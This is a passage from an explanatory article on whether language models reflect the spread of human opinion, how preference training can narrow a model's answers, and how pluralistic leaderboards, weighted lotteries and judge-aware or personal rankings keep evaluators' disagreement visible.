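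*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites work showing that how closely a model matches people depends on whether researchers read its internal probabilities, sample its answers or ask it to state a distribution. It also cites evidence that correcting for the order and labels of answer options pushes a model's answers towards an even spread, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. The study tests 47 language models on the relationships between answers as well as on each answer separately, which makes it harder for a model to score well by spreading its answers evenly.

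Comparing the model with a coin flip would also help. If a model answers yes 80% of the time, its match with a group that splits 90 to 10 in favor of yes is 0.90, while a coin flip's is 0.60. With a group that splits 55 to 45, the model's match falls to 0.75 and the coin's rises to 0.95.

### Whether post-training narrows the range of answers

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text, including training on preferences. In theory, preference training can turn the random model into the majority model. Suppose a model starts by saying yes 60% of the time, and 60% of annotators prefer yes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward for yes is then ln 1.5, or 0.41, higher than the reward for no. By the earlier formula for trading reward off against the penalty, the trained model says yes 69% of the time if the penalty strength λ is 1, and 99% of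 the time if λ is 0.1, even though 40% of annotators prefer no.

The OpenAI model text-davinci-003 behaved much like this. Santurkar and colleagues found that it usually gave one option a probability above 99%, and that its answers approached the most common views of liberals and moderates. For instance, it expressed 99% approval of Joe Biden. It would have seemed highly representative of Democrats if judged only against each group's most common answer.

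Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested for narrowing with five pairs of small models, one in each pair with preference training and one without. They used each model to simulate 150 people and asked every simulated person twice which colour they associated with each of 199 words. As with annotators, if the simulated people differ in lasting ways, two of them should disagree with each other more than one person's first and second answers do.

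Human participants scored 15.82 on the resulting measure of diversity, and every model scored far lower. Models with preference training generally scored lower than their counterparts without it, except for the Gemma pair when the researchers made the models' output more random.

In a second task, people and models answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. An algorithm used the answers to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of the same thing. For humans, this probability averaged 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. It was about 8 percentage points lower for models with preference training than for those without, and most models showed no more diversity in their concepts of politicians than of animals.

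Four of the five preference-trained models had learned from AI feedback. The fifth, Llama-Chat, had learned from human feedback, but the model it was paired with gave too many invalid answers to be included in either task. The direct comparisons therefore provide little evidence about training on human preferences. All the models had 7 billion parameters, and associations with colours and animals are very different from political opinions.

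Murthy and colleagues also tried to increase diversity by describing a different person in each prompt, but adding unrelated or scrambled text increased it more. This may partly reflect the colour measure, which is the absolute difference between each simulated person's own variation and the variation across the population. Random variation can raise this number without creating any lasting differences between the simulated people.

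Simulated answers can vary too little even when their average is nearly right. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared a model's predictions with people's 2026 answers in a preregistered test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model predicted an average of 0.58 for how long people kept their windows open, close to the true 0.61. But it predicted a variance of 0.03, far below the true 0.13. For a few questions, including one about using one's own vehicle, it predicted slightly too much variation.

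Models can also be trained to match the distribution of a population's answers. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict what share of a country's respondents would choose each option. This could make models better at predicting opinion without changing how an ordinary chatbot answers when it isn't asked to imitate a country.

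### Why resemblance does not show origin

The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported on a company's test of five models: GPT, Claude, Grok, Llama and Qwen. The company chose ten questions from the World Values Survey on which Canadians and Americans differ most, and asked each model to answer as an American, as a Canadian and with no assigned identity. Overall, the models agreed with Canadians more often than with Americans. American companies made four of the models and a Chinese company made Qwen, so this agreement doesn't show that Canadians trained them.

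Even when the groups whose views a model matches resemble its annotators, the annotators may not be the cause. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's models resembled the annotators described in an earlier OpenAI paper, who were mostly young and often had degrees. Hardly any were over 65, an age group that the models matched poorly. But the researchers did not conclude that the annotators had caused the pattern, because OpenAI had not published the data or the annotators' identities for the models it sold. Models trained only on text, without annotators, also matched older people poorly.

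Durmus and colleagues studied a model initially trained mostly on English text, with human feedback mostly from North Americans. Its developers had also trained it on written principles, some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and some encouraging it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. The views it expressed were still closest to those of Western populations. The researchers think the English text and North American feedback are the likely reason, but they did not train versions of the model that would separate the effects of the two.

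Written principles can shape survey answers without representing any group's opinion. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, reorganises the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the limits within which developers and users direct the model (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The company says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026). The published text is therefore an unreliable guide to what shaped a particular answer.

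A model that follows a principle of letting people make up their own minds might avoid taking sides by choosing the middle option. It would then resemble whichever population chooses that option most often, but for different reasons. The model that Durmus and colleagues studied gave "Depends on the situation" a probability of 67% on the question about unmarried sex. In a written answer, it added that as an AI system it did not make moral judgments, whereas a person who chooses "depends" is usually making one.

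To trace an opinion to its source, developers would have to train several copies of the same starting model, changing only the annotators or only the principles, and give each copy the same survey. Durmus and colleagues ran a more limited test, varying the amount of training on human feedback, and found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. The text the model first learned from may have mattered more. Or much of that text and most of the feedback may have come from people with similar views, so that more feedback reinforced opinions the model already expressed.

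## Rankings and reports that keep disagreement visible

Two groups of users can split their votes identically on every pair of models, yet the resulting leaderboard may serve one group far better than the other. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two populations that rank six models, A to F.

### Two populations with the same results

- **Population 1:** 60% of users rank the models ABCDEF from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them FEDCBA.
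- **Population 2:** Ten rankings are equally common: ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC, ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA and ACDFEB.

In both populations, every pair splits 60 to 40 in favour of the model that comes first in the alphabet. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard therefore ranks the models from A to F both times.

Suppose users try the top three models and keep the one they like best. In population 2, half the users like A best, 30% like B best and 20% like C best, so everyone finds their favourite. In population 1, 40% of users find only the three models they like least. Moving F into the top three would give them their favourite, but the pairwise results don't show that F matters more in population 1 than in population 2.

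Asking the same person a second question would distinguish the two populations. In population 1, everyone who prefers F to A also prefers F to B, while in population 2 nobody who prefers F to A does.

### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues use a standard from the theory of committee elections. The top k models on a leaderboard are locally stable if, for every model outside the top k, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to all k of them. A ranking is locally stable if it passes this test for every k.

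The ranking from A to F fails in population 1 because 40% of users prefer F to A, B and C, and the limit for the top three is one-third. The ranking A, F, B, C, D, E passes at every k.

The standard guarantees fairly little to each group. If 40% of users like the same models, they might expect two of the top five places, but local stability guarantees them only one acceptable model. A group smaller than 1/k of users has no guarantee. Stricter standards give larger groups more places, but they can be impossible to check. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always tell whether a top k meets one of these standards, even if users rank any k models at a time.

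### How the ranking works and what it costs

The algorithm first chooses a shortlist of k models. It works in rounds:

1. It computes a lottery over small sets of models, such that few users would prefer any particular outside model to a set drawn from the lottery.
2. It adds one of these sets to the shortlist, choosing the one that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied. A user counts as satisfied if their favourite in the chosen set is at least as good as their favourite in a randomly drawn set about a quarter of the time or more.
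3. It sets the satisfied users aside and repeats the process for everyone else.

Each round fills about half the remaining places and leaves at most about a quarter of the remaining users unsatisfied. In the proof, users satisfied in the first round add at most 8/k to the share who might prefer some outside model to the whole shortlist. Those satisfied in the second round add at most 4/k, those in the third 2/k, and so on, so the total is at most 16/k plus a small sampling error.

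To produce a ranking, the algorithm joins shortlists of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models, which raises the bound to 64/k. Since no share can exceed 100%, any shortlist of 16 or fewer models meets the guarantee automatically, as do the top 64 places of any ranking. The case for using the method on an ordinary leaderboard therefore depends on simulations.

The number of comparisons each user must make grows roughly in proportion to k. In one simulated run with 20 models, the algorithm questioned 39,080 users, with a median of 24 comparisons each and a maximum of 95. A simpler version, which adds one model at a time and lacks a strong guarantee, needed a median of only five comparisons but questioned 74,150 users. By contrast, Arena's January 2024 dataset had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each, according to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking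 under Heterogeneity?*

The algorithm also has to choose each comparison based on earlier answers, so researchers can't run it on votes a leaderboard has already collected. And it assumes that users never contradict their own rankings, but real annotators often do.

### A test based on LMArena votes

To compare the rankings, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated a population using LMArena votes from 2025. They fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking of the 20 highest-ranked models to each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each simulated user belonged to one category and had a ranking that varied randomly around that category's ranking. Each pair of models that a user ordered differently from the category made the user's ranking less likely by a factor of φ, a setting that controlled how much rankings varied.

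With little variation (φ = 0.1), the standard leaderboard ranking failed the stability test for the top four and the top five. With moderate variation (φ = 0.5), it failed for the top five. With high variation (φ = 0.9), it passed for every k because users no longer formed large groups with similar tastes. Both new methods passed for every k at all three settings.

The category rankings suggest why the standard ranking failed. An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in two categories that supplied 17% and 13% of users, but only sixth overall. When users closely follow their category's ranking, nearly 30% of them prefer the preview to all of the top five models. That share exceeds the limits of 25% for the top four and 20% for the top five. In the example rankings published for φ = 0.1, the new methods put the preview second and third.

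This failure would hardly matter to many users, because the top model overall, the later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, came second in the larger of the two categories. Local stability measures how many people prefer an outside model, but not how strongly.

The simulation is also only partly based on real data, because it uses prompt categories in place of types of user. A person who asks for both code and poems would belong to two categories. The results show that a standard ranking can fail under plausible conditions, but not that Arena's actual users form such groups.

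### Choosing a set of winners

Khalaf and colleagues propose reporting a set of models with weights instead of a ranking. They start from the maximal lottery, which gives each model a probability so that a model drawn with those probabilities wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. The lottery applies the idea behind Nash learning from human feedback to whole models. A model that wins a majority against every other gets all the weight, but if the majorities form a cycle, several models share it.

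In a maximal lottery, adding an exact copy of a model splits that model's weight and leaves the others unchanged. This is useful because developers often release several similar versions, and extra versions can change a Bradley–Terry ranking. But a maximal lottery uses only pooled pairwise results, so it can't distinguish the two populations above and gives A all the weight in both.

Small changes in who votes can also change the lottery abruptly. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, two groups compare three models:

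| | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 beats model 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 2 beats model 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 1 beats model 3 | 80% | 20% |

If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 wins a majority against every other model and gets all the weight. If they cast 49%, the majorities form a cycle, and models 1 and 3 get 49.5% of the weight each, while model 2 gets 1%.

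The robust lottery protects against such shifts by choosing the weights with the best worst-case result across a range of possible group shares. At its most cautious setting, the range includes every possible mix, even one in which everyone belongs to the same group.

In the example, this setting gives two-thirds of the weight to model 1 and one-third to model 2. The lottery then wins at least 40% of the time in both groups against any rival. Putting all the weight on model 1 would guarantee only 20%, because Spanish speakers usually prefer model 3. Oddly, model 2 gets a third of the weight even though 80% of choices in both groups favour model 1 over it. It gets that weight because it beats model 3 among Spanish speakers.

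Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on LMArena votes grouped by prompt language. The ordinary maximal lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust version spread the weight over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. They also tested the method on HUMAINE, grouping people by ethnicity. On votes held back for testing, greater robustness raised the win rate in the worst-served groups in both datasets and modestly lowered it in the best-served groups.

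The robust lottery's win rate also dropped less on new votes. In the LMArena data, the ordinary lottery's overall win rate was about 6 percentage points lower on the held-back votes than on the votes used to compute the lottery. For the most cautious robust lottery, the gap was about 2 points.

However, the version they tested guards against errors in the size of each group but not in its preferences, because it uses each group's observed win rates with only light smoothing. The LMArena data had 2,565 votes on Chinese prompts for 253 pairs of models, or about ten per pair, so chance could decide which models the robust lottery includes.

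Someone must also decide how to use the weights. Giving each user a randomly drawn model does not match people with the models they like. In population 1, if the groups were labelled, the most cautious lottery would give A and F half the weight each, and half the users would get their least favourite model. If users could choose between A and F instead, everyone could get a model they like.

### Separating consensus from disagreement

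A further approach estimates what judges have in common and how each one departs from it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, use "judge" for any source of comparisons, whether a person or an AI model. In their method, judge k gives item i the score

sₖᵢ = γₖ μᵢ + dₖᵢ

Here μᵢ is the consensus score of item i, the average across judges. The sensitivity γₖ is how strongly judge k responds to the consensus, and it averages 1. The term dₖᵢ is judge k's remaining disagreement about item i. It averages zero across judges and comes from a small number of shared patterns, such as a taste for polished writing. The resulting scores predict the judge's choices as in the Bradley–Terry model.

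Suppose a programming expert and two generalists judge three answers to a coding question:

| | Expert's score | Each generalist's score | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but terse | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Polished, with a fatal bug | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Incomplete | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1 |

If each judge makes the same number of comparisons, the correct answer beats the buggy one only 31% of the time. More votes of the same kind would make the wrong order on a standard leaderboard look more certain. The new method's consensus ranking also puts the buggy answer first, but its results show that one judge consistently disagrees. Because the results don't show whether this judge is the expert, a person still has to find out why the judges differ.

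Yu and colleagues tested how well the method predicts comparisons they had not used to fit it. On data from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), it was right 65% of the time, compared with 58% for a standard Bradley–Terry model. It beat the standard model by 6 and 9 percentage points on two other public datasets and by about 1 point on a fourth. At least one of the judges in the Chatbot Arena analysis, GLM-4.5-Air, was an AI model, so these results are weak evidence about how well the method would work with human voters.

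Separating out disagreement gives only limited protection against manipulation. In a stress test, the researchers added a source that always favoured certain models and made about as many comparisons as all the other judges together. On the Chatbot Arena data, the new consensus had a correlation of only 0.17 with the original, while the standard ranking had a correlation of 0.03 with its own original. On the fourth dataset, both methods produced rankings that were negatively correlated with their originals.

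### A leaderboard for each person

A site could also rank the models separately for each user. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) did this for 115 Chatbot Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times. The average correlation between a user's Bradley–Terry ranking and the overall ranking was just 0.04. The paper concludes that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most people.

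Their other results cast doubt on that conclusion. When they ranked models with Elo, a rating system from chess that adjusts scores after each vote, the average correlation was 0.43. The users and votes were the same, so much of the apparent disagreement must come from the ranking method. A Bradley–Terry fit is especially unstable with few votes, because a model that has never lost has no finite best-fitting score.

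Even a correlation of 0.43 may not indicate much disagreement. A user who casts 25 votes on 20 models sees each model two or three times. If everyone had the same preferences and the models' true win rates were evenly spaced from 25% to 75%, that user's observed win rates would correlate with the true ones at only about 0.45. For a user with 59 votes, about the average number of prompts per user in this study, the correlation would be about 0.6. Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the correlations differed from zero. Comparing them with the correlations for simulated users who all share the overall ranking would better show how much real users differ.

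### What each method needs and whom it can miss

| Method | What it needs | What it reports | Whom it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard leaderboard | Anonymous votes | One ranking | Minorities that lose most pairwise votes |
| Pluralistic leaderboard | Several comparisons per user, chosen in response to earlier answers | One ranking that aims to include something for every large group | Groups smaller than 1/k, and people whose tastes change with the task |
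| Maximal lottery | Anonymous votes | A weighted set of models | Minorities that lose most pairwise votes |
| Robust lottery | Votes with group labels | A weighted set of models | Minorities within a labelled group |
| Judge-aware ranking | Many comparisons from each identified judge | A consensus and each judge's departures from it | People who vote rarely |
| Personal leaderboards | Many votes from each user | One ranking per person | People who vote rarely |

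The pluralistic leaderboard does not require anyone to name the groups in advance, so it can protect a group whose members share no demographic trait, provided they answer enough questions. A robust lottery can work with one vote per person, but it protects only groups identified in the data.

In its main form, judge-aware ranking requires each judge's comparisons to connect all the items. With 20 models, that means at least 19 comparisons per judge. This is practical for a small panel of paid experts or AI judges, but not for most visitors to a public leaderboard.

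### The case for a single ranking

A single ranking is easy to understand and uses every vote. Pooling the LMArena votes gives about 147 comparisons per pair of models, compared with about ten for Chinese prompts alone. Pooling loses real detail, but the differences that appear in separate results for small groups can be mostly noise.

Focusing on the worst-served group makes this problem more serious. Suppose ten groups are each evenly split between two models, and each group makes 13 comparisons, about as many as HUMAINE's smallest ethnic group supplied per pair of models. One model's lowest win rate across the ten groups would average about 29%, even though its true rate in every group is 50%.

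A pluralistic ranking also changes what a high position means. In population 1, F comes second in the stable ranking, although 60% of users like it least. Someone who doesn't know their own tastes would do better to try B. A site that adopted such a ranking would need to explain that users should try the top few models as a set.

A single ranking can order models by average utility instead of using the Borda order that standard training and leaderboards produce. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* estimates this ranking by having the same user compare the same two models several times on the same task. The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models. One proposed method varies the number of repeats at random, and in simulations it needed an average of between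 1 and 2.24 comparisons per user and task. Users' memory of their earlier answers is a problem here too, because the proof treats the repeated answers as independent.

### Who counts as the public

Every method also depends on whose judgments researchers collect. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) argues that this choice affects which concerns seem important and how researchers can interpret people's views. Dai considers several possible answers to the title question in the essay, which grew out of a workshop on public feedback about AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

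Researchers could study users, whose conversations and posts show how people use AI in ordinary life, but usually not why they use it or what happens afterwards. Users also differ from the general public. Dai describes poll results in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A leaderboard could represent every group of its voters fairly and still leave out people who avoid chatbots or who object to a data centre near their home.

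Researchers can instead recruit participants for a study or poll. This lets them ask specific questions and balance the sample by age or ethnicity, as HUMAINE does. But the setting is less natural, and pay may affect who takes part. According to Dai, a typical academic study promises at most $10 an hour, below the minimum wage in 30 US states.

A third option is to evaluate AI systems after release by combining individual reports of problems from the public, as Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. People can report problems that no researcher thought to ask about, and they don't have to compare two models. But they can only report harms that they notice and connect to an AI system, and those with the time and confidence to complain may report more often. The number of reports from a group therefore can't show how common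 a problem is without separate information about how many of its members use the system and how readily they report.
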